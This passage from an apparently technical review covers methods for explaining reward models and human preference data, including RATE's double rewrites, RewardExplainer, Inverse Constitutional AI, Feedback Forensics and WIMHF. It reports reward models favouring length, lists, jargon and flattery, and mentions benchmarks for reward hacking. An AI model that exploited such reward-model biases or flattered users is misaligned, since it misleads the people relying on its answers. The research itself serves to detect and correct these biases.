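effect = average of [r(x, y with the trait) − r(x, y without the trait)],

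where the two versions of y are the same in every other way. Such versions form a counterfactual pair. A dataset almost never contains both, so someone has to write the missing one, and in practice this is usually a language model.

### Rewriting a response twice

Language models can make changes they weren't asked to make when they edit a text. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when asked to change one property of a text and nothing else, nearly always corrected typos as well. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the effect of the corrections along with that of the intended change.

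Their solution is to ask for a second rewrite that reverses the first, and then to leave the original out of the comparison. Both remaining versions have been through the editor, so both should have their typos corrected. For a response that has the trait, the estimate is

δ = r(trait removed, then restored) − r(trait removed).

For a response that lacks it, the estimate is

δ = r(trait added) − r(trait added, then removed).

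The average of δ over all responses is the RATE estimate of the trait's effect.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a trait that should have no effect, namely whether a film review begins with a vowel. They inserted typos into the reviews that did begin with a vowel, and scored all the reviews with FsfairX, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues had tested for formatting. Two of the reviews, from a run with typos in 30% of the words, received these scores:

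| Review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Begins with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, as if the reward model strongly penalized initial vowels. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the first review and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. The double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, an average of −0.05. The full set of reviews showed the same pattern. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the first two estimates moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

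Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two conditions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their contribution to the score must simply add to the trait's. Suppose the editor adds an exclamation mark whenever it makes a review positive, but never when it makes one negative. The mark then appears in only one of the two versions being compared, and its effect is counted as an effect of sentiment. They present the proof as showing that the method can work, and don't claim that the conditions usually hold.

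For widely used reward models, simple comparisons of labelled responses gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and a smaller effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported "length bias" of reward models may come from comparing texts that also differ in other ways. The company NCSOFT designed a reward model to correct biases in FsfairX, including one toward length. The new model improved less on length than the simple comparison suggested, and it may also have begun to penalise complexity. RATE is cheap enough to use routinely, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

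The average can still hide a difference between adding a trait and removing it. Reber and colleagues found that making unhelpful responses helpful can change their scores by a substantially different amount than making helpful responses unhelpful. Someone who wants to know what a policy could gain by adding a trait needs the effect on responses that lack it.

### Comparing reward models with people

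RATE measures how strongly a reward model responds to a trait, but not whether people respond the same way. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore showed edited pairs to both people and models. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many general claims in place of a few specific ones). For each trait, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then used RATE's double rewrite to produce counterfactual pairs. Three people judged each pair. The researchers compared the majority verdict with the verdicts of four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork collection, and three commercial language models used as judges.

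For each trait, skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the trait, and miscalibration is the share in which its preference differs from the human majority. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. But people liked lists too, so miscalibration for lists was only about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, it was above 50%. The strongest preference, for lists, was therefore the one that best matched human judgment, and showing this required human labels as well as the models' scores.

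Sycophancy shows why both numbers are necessary. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of the pairs. If two judges each choose the flattering version half the time, independently of each other, their choices will differ on about half of the pairs. The commercial models chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the majority vote of three people is a noisy standard. With 100 pairs per trait, the 95% interval around a figure near 50% extends about ten percentage points in each direction.

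Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one response in a pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a small imbalance compared with the reward models' strong preference for jargon in the edited pairs. Across the five traits, the correlation between having more of the trait and being preferred averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. They conclude that reward models may amplify slight patterns in their data. This is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining a reward model on balanced data, as Zhang and colleagues did when they removed lists and bold text. Some of the preference for jargon may have come from the base models.

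People also favoured jargon less in the edited pairs than in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a trait is easier to notice when little else differs. If so, editing the text also changes the way people judge it, and the result may not carry over to ordinary pairs, which differ in many ways at once.

They also tried to correct the reward models by training them further on edited pairs of responses. They took pairs in which neither response had the trait and added it to the rejected one, keeping the original label. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured these two traits more often than people did, so training against the traits overcorrected. Treating every measured preference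 as a fault and training it away is therefore risky.

### Letting a language model propose the traits

RATE estimates an average over many responses, while Contrastive Explanations (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses edits to explain individual decisions. According to *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the method edits a pair of responses along attributes from a fixed list, such as clarity or correctness, to see how the reward model's preference changes. It can only find explanations on the list, and each new pair requires a new set of edits.

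RewardExplainer trains a language model, the explainer, to read a pair of responses and propose "mechanisms" rather than choose from a fixed list. A mechanism is a short description of something the higher-scoring response does and the lower-scoring one does less or not at all. Each mechanism must then pass two tests: adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response must raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response must lower its score.

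One example asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. One response worked through steps to the answer 24 and scored 4.81. The other just stated 4 and scored 2.39. The explainer proposed that the reward model favours a step-by-step explanation. Adding steps to the short response raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.59, so the mechanism passed. Both answers are wrong, so the reward model apparently rewarded the steps even though they led to a wrong answer.

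The test results also serve as training data. GPT-4o first wrote mechanisms for about 4,800 pairs, and the explainer learned to imitate them. The explainer then proposed its own mechanisms for 4,000 pairs, and DPO trained it to make the mechanisms that passed the test more probable than those that failed.

He and colleagues evaluated the trained explainers on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. Depending on the explainer and the reward model, 38% to 48% of the mechanisms passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for mechanisms that GPT-4o wrote without this training and 19% to 23% for Contrastive Explanations. Edits that moved scores up or down at random would pass 25% of the time. They also gave a labelling model one mechanism at a time and asked which response fitted it better. It picked the higher-scoring response 82% to 92% of the time. So most of the mechanisms correctly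 described how the higher-scoring response differed, but fewer than half identified something that moved the score in both directions when edited.

To look for undesirable preferences, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a mechanism only if it passed both edits and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the survivors into six mechanisms. He and colleagues illustrate them with edits to a one-sentence answer, which tells a user to expect around 70% accuracy from an updated model:

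| Mechanism | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the same content at greater length | States the 70% figure twice |
| Polished prestige style | Uses more formal or technical wording | "anticipate an accuracy level" |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates details from the prompt | Mentions the earlier accuracy of 68% |
| Scope broadening | Adds related matters that nobody asked about | Brings up precision and recall |
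| Assertive decisiveness | Uses stronger wording | "should expect" instead of "can expect" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds precise-looking confidence figures | Claims 80–90% confidence |

The last two seem to conflict, though a reward model could favour both a firm tone and a number that makes the answer look careful. In the example, the confidence figure has no basis in the prompt. Fifty pairs are enough to suggest candidates but not to measure them. The procedure checks only whether scores move in the expected direction, not how much each mechanism adds on average or how often it matters.

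He and colleagues then used mechanisms found in this way to retrain each of the three reward models. As Bharadwaj and colleagues had done, they added the unwanted behaviour to rejected responses. They mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones, and trained a control version of each reward model on the same total amount of ordinary data. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench, two tests of whether superficial features mislead a reward model, gave these scores:

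| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

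Targeted data did better than ordinary data, the control, in every row, but ordinary data alone produced much of the improvement on RewardHackBench. For RM-Mistral-7B, it produced 6.0 of the 8.5 points gained. For Skywork-Reward-V2, the newest and strongest of the three models, the targeted pairs added less than half a point on either test. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general judgment, changed by −1.3 to +1.7 points.

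### Errors from lists, labels and edits

A study that starts from a list of traits can find only the traits on that list. Obi and colleagues' categories came from philosophy journals and include nothing about length or layout, the traits with the clearest effects on votes. RewardExplainer loosens this limit but does not remove it. The instructions for GPT-4o's first set of mechanisms mention unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, which closely resemble three of the six mechanisms it later found. The explainer's training data also included edited pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Other methods start from the differences within a dataset and name them afterwards, so they depend less on what researchers expect.

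Labels are another source of error. When people checked 500 of the value classifier's labels, 84% were correct. The classifier did worst on empathy and well-being, two of the values that most concerned Obi and colleagues. Random errors make effects look smaller. Suppose half of all responses have a trait that adds 1 point to the score, and the labels are wrong for 16% of the responses with the trait and 16% of those without it. Then 84% of the responses labelled as having the trait have it, as do 16% of the others, so the measured effect is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 points.

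Systematic errors are worse because they can create a false effect. If a labelling model tends to call well-formatted answers helpful, a reward model that scores answers only on formatting will appear to reward helpfulness. Revel and colleagues found that some of their labels changed with the choice of labelling model, and they warn that using language models to assess how well other models have learned human values can be circular.

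Edits avoid some of these problems, but an edit rarely changes only one thing. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of length, the short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds that the exercise could be jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, and replaces "stress" with a remark about cortisol levels, so it is also more specific and more technical. The double rewrite does not help here, because these changes come with the added length and disappear when the text is shortened again.

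He and colleagues' edits have a similar problem. In one of their examples, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response says confusingly that cattle have "wings or the ability to fly" but cannot fly naturally. To test whether the reward model favours a direct answer at the start, the editor inserted a sentence saying that cattle cannot fly, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The new sentence answers directly but also clears up the confusion, so the test doesn't show which of these raised the score.

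RewardExplainer also compares originals with single rewrites, without RATE's correction. Requiring success in both directions gives some protection against side effects of rewriting. If rewriting made every text more polished and the reward model scored polished text higher, adding any behaviour would tend to raise the score, but removing it would often fail to lower the score. For eight of the nine trained explainers, additions did succeed more often than removals, which is the pattern such a side effect would produce.

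No objective standard exists for a perfect counterfactual pair, and Reber and colleagues accept that judging the quality of rewrites is partly subjective. To detect side effects, they compare the scores of the original texts with the scores of the same texts after two rewrites. If the editor had changed only the chosen trait, the second rewrite would have restored the original distribution of scores. For sentiment on hh-rlhf, the distribution had shifted.

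## Summarising a preference dataset as written principles

Researchers can show a language model the pairs in a dataset, along with the choices, and ask it what might explain them, instead of starting from a fixed list of traits. The aim is a constitution, a short list of written principles that reproduces the choices. The term comes from Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write the principles and a language model applies them when it judges responses. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) inferred the principles from the judgments instead.

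### Inverse Constitutional AI

They define the problem as finding the constitution c that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n,

where p_o stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that a language model M, the judge, makes when it reads c. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match. The limit of n principles, five in most of the experiments, keeps the list short enough for a person to read. Nobody can search every possible list, so the algorithm looks for a good one in five steps:

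1. Generating: a language model reads one pair at a time, with the choice, and proposes rules of at most ten words, each beginning "Select the response that". One version of the instructions asks for rules that favour bad responses, because a single neutral prompt tended to produce too narrow a range.
2. Clustering: the algorithm groups principles with similar embeddings, since the model will have proposed many of them more than once.
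3. Sampling: it picks one principle at random from each group.
4. Testing: a labelling model reads the pairs without the choices and decides, for each principle, whether it favours the first response, the second or neither.
5. Filtering: the algorithm drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or do more harm than good, ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top n.

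Under this ranking, a principle that applies to 60 pairs and predicts 36 of them correctly scores 12, the same as one that applies to 12 pairs and predicts them all correctly. Testing is necessary because a reason that sounds convincing for one pair may fail for most others. When Findeis and colleagues replaced testing and filtering with a random selection of principles, accuracy on one artificial dataset fell from 86.7% to 51.7%, about the level of guessing.

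### Known rules and reversed labels

That dataset was one of three that Findeis and colleagues built from known rules, with ten pairs for each of three rules. The first used arbitrary rules about pets, colours and ice cream, such as preferring cats to dogs. The second preferred truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo, as the judge, reproduced these shares of the choices, averaged over six runs:

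| Rules behind the labels | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Conventional | 100% | 92.2% |
| Conventional, reversed | 0% | 84.4% |

The judge labelled the same 30 pairs that were used to produce the constitutions, so these figures show that the method can summarise existing choices, but they don't show that the summary applies to new ones.

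Findeis and colleagues say that the colour rule preferred green to blue, but none of the three constitutions they print for this dataset mentions green, and two favour blue. Their description of the data is probably wrong, because the best constitution favoured blue and still reproduced 29 of the 30 choices. It could hardly have done so if green had won all ten colour pairs.

A harder test used AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs that four people each judged. Findeis and colleagues derived constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. With the labels reversed, a constitution raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.9% to 66.4%, but inverting GPT-4o's usual answers would have given 72.3%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to a model's usual preferences may bring out an "opposite persona", which reverses its judgment even on pairs that no principle covers. If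 so, the constitution may have conveyed little more than that the labels were reversed. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39.5% with the same constitutions, so the result also depends on whether the judge can follow principles that conflict with its usual preferences.

### Principles found in real datasets

To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. The table below gives four of these principles in shortened wording. Each cell shows a principle's accuracy where it applied, followed by the share of pairs to which it applied:

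| Select the response that… | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a numbered list | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| is "overly lengthy" | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| is too vague | 30% (16%) | 27% (10%) | 26% (23%) |
| puts neutrality ahead of information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

In the last row, PRISM's participants tended to choose the more neutral response, while Chatbot Arena's voters tended to reject it. A developer who mixes the two datasets would want to know this. The 57% in the second row is harder to interpret. The labelling model applied "overly lengthy" to 97% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, and it is unlikely that nearly every pair contained an excessively long answer. The model probably just labelled the longer response in each pair, in which case the 57% is evidence that voters preferred longer responses, not that they preferred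 excessively long ones.

The choice of pairs can also create a misleading principle. Findeis and colleagues used the method to investigate why PRISM participants from one region had ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high. They took 30 pairs in which these participants had preferred Mistral-7b to another model. The resulting constitutions mostly prescribed concise answers, and on average they reproduced 77.2% of the choices, compared with 58.3% without a constitution. But because Mistral-7b won every pair, any consistent feature of its answers would have predicted the choices just as well, so conciseness may not be why these participants preferred it.

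Findeis and colleagues accept that a principle can match the choices without having guided anyone, and that very different constitutions can fit the same data. They argue that an undesirable principle is still worth finding, because a reward model trained on the data could learn it too. Failing to find such a principle is much weaker evidence, because a preference that matters in only 2% of pairs, such as one about a particular kind of dangerous request, would fail the 10% threshold even if it predicted every one of those choices.

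### Measuring the strength of each trait

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, turned the testing step into a public toolkit. Users can take traits from a curated list or have Inverse Constitutional AI propose them. A labelling model then decides which response in each pair shows a trait more, and the toolkit calculates

strength = κ × relevance.

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the labelling model picks one response over the other. Cohen's kappa, κ, measures how far its picks agree with the annotators' choices beyond chance. The toolkit sets chance agreement at one half, so κ = 2p − 1, where p is the share of relevant pairs in which annotators chose the response with more of the trait. Multiplying this out gives

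strength = (agreements − disagreements) / all pairs,

which is the score that Inverse Constitutional AI uses to rank principles, divided by the size of the dataset.

In data from Chatbot Arena, the strongest traits were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11), while conciseness had a strength of −0.09. These numbers look small partly because strength combines how often two responses differ on a trait with how well that difference predicts which one wins. A trait that differs in every pair and wins 55% of the time has a strength of 0.10, as does one that differs in a tenth of the pairs and always wins. Refusing to answer had a strength of only −0.05, although Movva and colleagues found that refusals greatly reduced a response's chance of winning in LMArena.

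The measure is the same for any source of labels, so it can also compare annotators. MultiPref includes judgments of the same pairs by experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo. The strength of verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels and 0.38 in GPT-4-Turbo's. Replacing the expert labels with cheaper ones would therefore have increased the reward for length. In the toolkit's terminology, such traits are "encouraged" by the data, but the term refers only to a correlation, not to cause or intent.

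### The "canonical basis" of preferences

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, asked whether a small number of preferences could account for most choices. They kept 18,319 pairs from Chatbot Arena that were in English, had a single exchange and did not end in a tie. They gave GPT-4o each pair and the choice made, and had it list likely reasons for that choice. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of pairs. The most common were clarity (48% of pairs), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

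Unlike Inverse Constitutional AI, this procedure never checks the reasons against other choices. The 48% for clarity is the share of pairs in which GPT-4o gave clarity as a reason. It doesn't reflect how often the clearer response lost, so clarity could be a common reason and still predict choices poorly.

The paper's main claim is that the 21 categories capture more than 89% of preferences, but it variously describes this figure as a share of the variation between individuals, of the dataset and of the 4,469 distinct preferences. The last description can't be right if the paper's category sizes are correct, because they add up to 2,752, or 62% of the distinct preferences. The figure may be a share of pairs. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test whether the categories predict choices, so the figure does not measure predictive accuracy.

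Fifty people judged the explanations. Each person saw 20 pairs, was told which response most people supposedly preferred, and ticked any plausible reasons from a list. The list contained one reason that GPT-4o had given for that pair, four drawn from wider sets of reasons, and "other reason(s)". People ticked GPT-4o's reason about 70% of the time and "other" 8%. This shows that the reasons usually suited the responses. It is weaker evidence of why the original voters chose as they did, because the raters, like GPT-4o, were explaining a choice that someone else had made.

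Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested whether the categories are useful for training. They used DPO to train two small models on the pairs in each category, giving 42 combinations of model and category. A language model's ratings of the category's trait rose significantly in 14 combinations and fell significantly in 3. Training one of the models on the conciseness pairs shortened its answers by about 60%, so that category clearly captured something in the data. Clarity, the most common category, did not improve significantly in either model and declined in one.

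### From a list to a decision

Even a well-tested list of principles doesn't fully explain the preferences in a dataset. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir et al., 2026) argues that such a list, or constitution, becomes a decision rule only when something combines its principles. The paper divides the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, a labelling model decides which response, if either, each principle favours in each pair, and an executor turns these votes, or the text of the principles, into one decision.

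A principle's coverage is the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it favours the chosen response. Reconstruction accuracy, which describes the whole system, is the share of held-out choices that the executor predicts correctly.

Suppose someone again asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A is a detailed numbered list that recommends hot water, which can set the stain. Response B is a short paragraph that correctly recommends cold water. The constitution has three principles, all of which apply:

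| Select the response that… | Accuracy on training pairs | Response favoured |
|---|---|---|
| uses a numbered list | 62% | A |
| gives more detail | 60% | A |
| is more factually accurate | 70% | B |

A majority vote of the three principles selects A by two to one, but a priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, selects B. The principles don't determine which method is right.

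Weighting the principles by their accuracy does not settle the conflict either. The log-odds in favour of A are ln(0.62/0.38) + ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.49 + 0.41 = 0.90, against ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 for B, so A wins narrowly. But adding the log-odds assumes that the first two principles are independent evidence. Numbered answers tend to be more detailed, so the sum counts some of the evidence twice, and a small correction for this would make B the winner. A language model that reads the three principles has to resolve the conflict to choose an answer, but its one-letter output does not show how it did so.

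### How much the executor matters

Clifford and colleagues measured the effect on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They used six language models, from the small GPT-5.4-nano to GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1, giving 18 combinations of dataset and model. For each combination they selected 30 principles, adding at each step the one that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs. They then compared a language-model judge with four transparent executors, which use only the votes.

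They also tried a refined method called ICAI+. It tests candidate principles on a small sample, discards those with low coverage or accuracy, and has the discoverer rewrite borderline ones after reading pairs on which they succeeded and failed. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions, such as asking for specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity". The averages on held-out pairs were as follows:

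| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Agreement with judge, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | – | 65.5% | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 73.4% | 64.6% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 71.0% | 62.5% | 75.2% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 72.8% | 64.6% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 67.3% | 62.3% | 74.8% |

With unrefined principles, the judge and the majority vote disagreed on 26.6% of the pairs. Two executors with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would disagree on about 47%. The accuracies also imply that only the judge was right on 15.2% of all pairs and only the vote on 11.4%, so the judge was right in just 57% of their disagreements.

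Some of the 3.8-point difference in accuracy between the judge and the majority vote probably comes from how Clifford and colleagues selected the principles. They chose the ones that worked best in a majority vote, so the vote fitted the training pairs too closely, and its accuracy dropped from 69.5% on those pairs to 60.7% on new ones. When they ranked principles by their individual scores in a separate comparison, the difference on new pairs was only 1.4 points, with the judge at 64.1% and the majority vote at 62.7%.

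The decision tree's poor result has a mathematical explanation. A tree tests one principle at a time, and each path ends in a leaf that gives the answer. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to reproduce a majority vote over an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles that is 16,384 leaves, whereas reproducing a priority vote takes only 59. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to rely on a few principles, even when the best rule is to count them all.

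Coverage and accuracy poorly predicted how well the whole system would do. In one run on AlpacaEval, the median unrefined principle applied to 0.4% of the 520 training pairs, or about two pairs, with 100% accuracy. On new pairs, these principles averaged 59% accuracy. The original algorithm's 10% threshold would have removed most of them, so part of ICAI+'s advantage comes from restoring a filter, although rewriting also helped. In another run, refinement raised average coverage from 9% to 60%, but across all 18 combinations it improved the judge's accuracy by only one point, because many of the better principles overlapped and so added little.

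### How much of the accuracy belongs to the judge

A language-model judge has preferences from its own training, and these often resemble the annotators'. Clifford and colleagues suggest that it uses them to fill gaps in a constitution, interpret vague wording and settle conflicts. If the principles settled 40% of the pairs with 60% accuracy, and the judge followed its own preferences on the rest with 68% accuracy, the overall accuracy would be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 68% = 64.8%. This is close to the figure in the table, although the principles would account for fewer than half of the decisions.

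Findeis and colleagues told their judge to choose at random when no rule applied. Clifford and colleagues asked theirs which response was "better overall" based on the principles, and gave no instruction for pairs that the principles did not cover.

The obvious check is to run the judge without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues report this comparison, but Clifford and colleagues do not. On AlpacaEval with its original labels, GPT-4o reproduced 72.6% of the choices with no constitution and 68.5% with one. Findeis and colleagues think the constitution made the judge concentrate on a few simple rules instead of using a more subtle understanding. The judge did better without the five principles, so the 68.5% is not evidence that they explain the choices.

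Constitutions can still change a judge's decisions. When GPT-4o used the constitutions from PRISM participants who favoured Mistral-7b to predict another group's choices, its accuracy fell from 57.1% to 37.9%. A constitution is most informative where the annotators' preferences differ from the judge's, because the judge cannot get those answers right by following its own preferences.

Another way to limit the judge's influence is to replace it with a majority vote over the refined principles. The vote is nearly as accurate as the judge, and a researcher can trace every decision to particular principles. But the votes still come from a language model, so the researcher also needs to know how much they depend on the choice of model.

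### Different readers of the same principles

Clifford and colleagues took ten unrefined principles from each of the six models and had all six apply them to the same pairs. Two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both applied it, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which response it favoured. The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0%, which is the figure for refined principles. Refinement made almost no difference here, even though it had brought the executors closer together.

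Even at the least random setting, repeated runs of the same model produced matching votes only 80.5% of the time. Repeating a run therefore changes 19.5% of the votes, and switching models changes 27.8%, so at most about a third of the disagreement between models is specific to the change of model. Much of the disagreement also involves the smaller models. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on 78% to 80% of votes, about the same rate as repeated runs of one model, while GPT-5.4-nano agreed with the others on only 65% to 67%.

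The choice of discoverer may matter more. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices, with each model judging its own constitution. DeepSeek's list included expressing understanding of the user's concern and staying in character. GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice about cash flow. Two people who each read a different list would form different ideas of what PRISM's participants wanted, and the accuracies are too close to favour either list.

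Clifford and colleagues recommend reporting all three roles along with any constitution. They also suggest having people examine the pairs on which the decision changes with the executor or the labelling model. In the carpet example, this would draw attention to the conflict between a detailed answer and a correct one, which the three principles don't resolve.

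## Finding the features that separate chosen from rejected responses

When a language model proposes the principles behind a dataset, the list depends on which model is used. WIMHF, a method from Movva and colleagues, instead searches numerically for consistent differences between paired responses and uses a language model only to describe each difference in words. It then tests which differences predict the choices.

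### From two responses to a named feature

Of the two answers about red wine on a carpet, A is a numbered list and B is a paragraph. WIMHF embeds both with an OpenAI embedding model and subtracts B's embedding from A's. A sparse autoencoder then represents the difference as 32 features, about four of which are active. WIMHF trains a separate autoencoder for each dataset on the embedding differences between its paired responses.

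Feature values can be positive or negative. A feature for lists might be +1.8 when only A has a list, −1.8 when only B has one, and 0 when the responses don't differ in this way. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive values. When Movva and colleagues used one of these, it tended to learn each trait twice, once for A and once for B.

Four active features per pair is an average. During training, the autoencoder keeps only the largest feature values across a whole batch, for example the top 400 for a batch of 100 pairs, and sets the rest to zero. A pair whose responses differ in many ways can therefore have seven active features, and a pair with nearly identical responses only one.

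Using 32 features is a judgment call. Movva and colleagues tried up to 128 and found that the extra features did not improve predictions and were often redundant. But in one dataset, Community Alignment, 72 of the 128 features were distinct and reliably named, compared with 24 of the 32. The shorter list summarizes common differences and could miss a rare but important one.

GPT-5 writes five candidate descriptions of each feature, each based on a different set of five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's values. GPT-5-mini then tests each description on 300 other pairs, judging whether it fits response A more (+1), response B more (−1) or neither (0). The fidelity of a description is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's values. WIMHF keeps the description with the highest fidelity. It drops the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant after a correction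 for testing many features.

This threshold is low. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the feature's values. The average fidelity was 0.33. Many of the names are clearly rough, although even a perfect description would score below 1 because a three-way judgment cannot match a continuous value exactly. Movva and colleagues treat the names as starting points and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values before relying on a name.

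The autoencoder does make features easier to name. Movva and colleagues replaced it with the 32 embedding dimensions that vary most and, separately, with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. On average across seven datasets, 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features had a description that passed the test, compared with 12.7 of the embedding dimensions and 4.9 of the PCA directions.

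They also repeated the analysis of hh-rlhf with a different embedding model and with a different random seed. They found similar features each time, though some of the matches are loose. For example, one feature found with OpenAI's embeddings was about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action, while its closest counterpart with the other embedding model was about brief answers that lack detail.

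The last step uses the labels. For each feature separately, WIMHF fits

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β·z + γ·ℓ),

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, so that a feature doesn't get credit for the effect of length. To make the results easier to read, Movva and colleagues also report how much A's predicted chance of winning changes when A has more of the trait instead of B. An effect of −31 points, for example, means that the response with the trait wins about 34.5% of the time and the other response about 65.5%, if they are equally long.

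Since each regression includes only one feature and length, two features that tend to occur together can both get credit for the same effect.

### What a dataset can measure and what it expresses

Every feature the autoencoder finds is a measurable preference because the responses differ on it, so annotators' choices could reveal a preference about it. Finding measurable preferences requires no labels. A feature is also an expressed preference if it predicts which response annotators chose.

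PRISM and Community Alignment show why the distinction matters. Annotators for both datasets received the same instruction, which was to start conversations about values with a language model. PRISM took its responses from 21 different models, at a setting that makes their output more varied. Community Alignment used a single model and asked it for four responses with "diverse values". Some of the resulting features, in shortened wording, were these:

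| Dataset | Feature | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 points |
| PRISM | Addresses a question about abortion with substantive information | +11 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 points |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Makes practical suggestions without ethical or systemic critique | +36 points |
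| Community Alignment | Focuses on luxury and exclusivity | −10 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 points |

PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question, so annotators' choices can show how people want a model to handle a question about abortion. Community Alignment's responses differ more in content, so the choices can show whether people prefer luxury or budget recommendations. Both projects gave annotators the same instructions, so this contrast probably comes from how they generated responses. A developer could generate a sample of responses, check which features vary and change the sampling method before paying annotators to compare responses. A trait missing from a list of 32 features may still vary, but less prominently than the listed ones.

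PRISM's participants disliked both definite opinions and refusals to take any position. Movva and colleagues conclude that participants wanted the model to respond, but with balance. Two other PRISM features are harder to reconcile. A neutral, impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions has an effect of +5 points, but a neutral, informational tone that avoids personal opinions has an effect of −8 points. Either the names omit whatever distinguishes these features or the smaller effect is noise. Finding out would require reading the pairs.

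### How much of the choices the features explain

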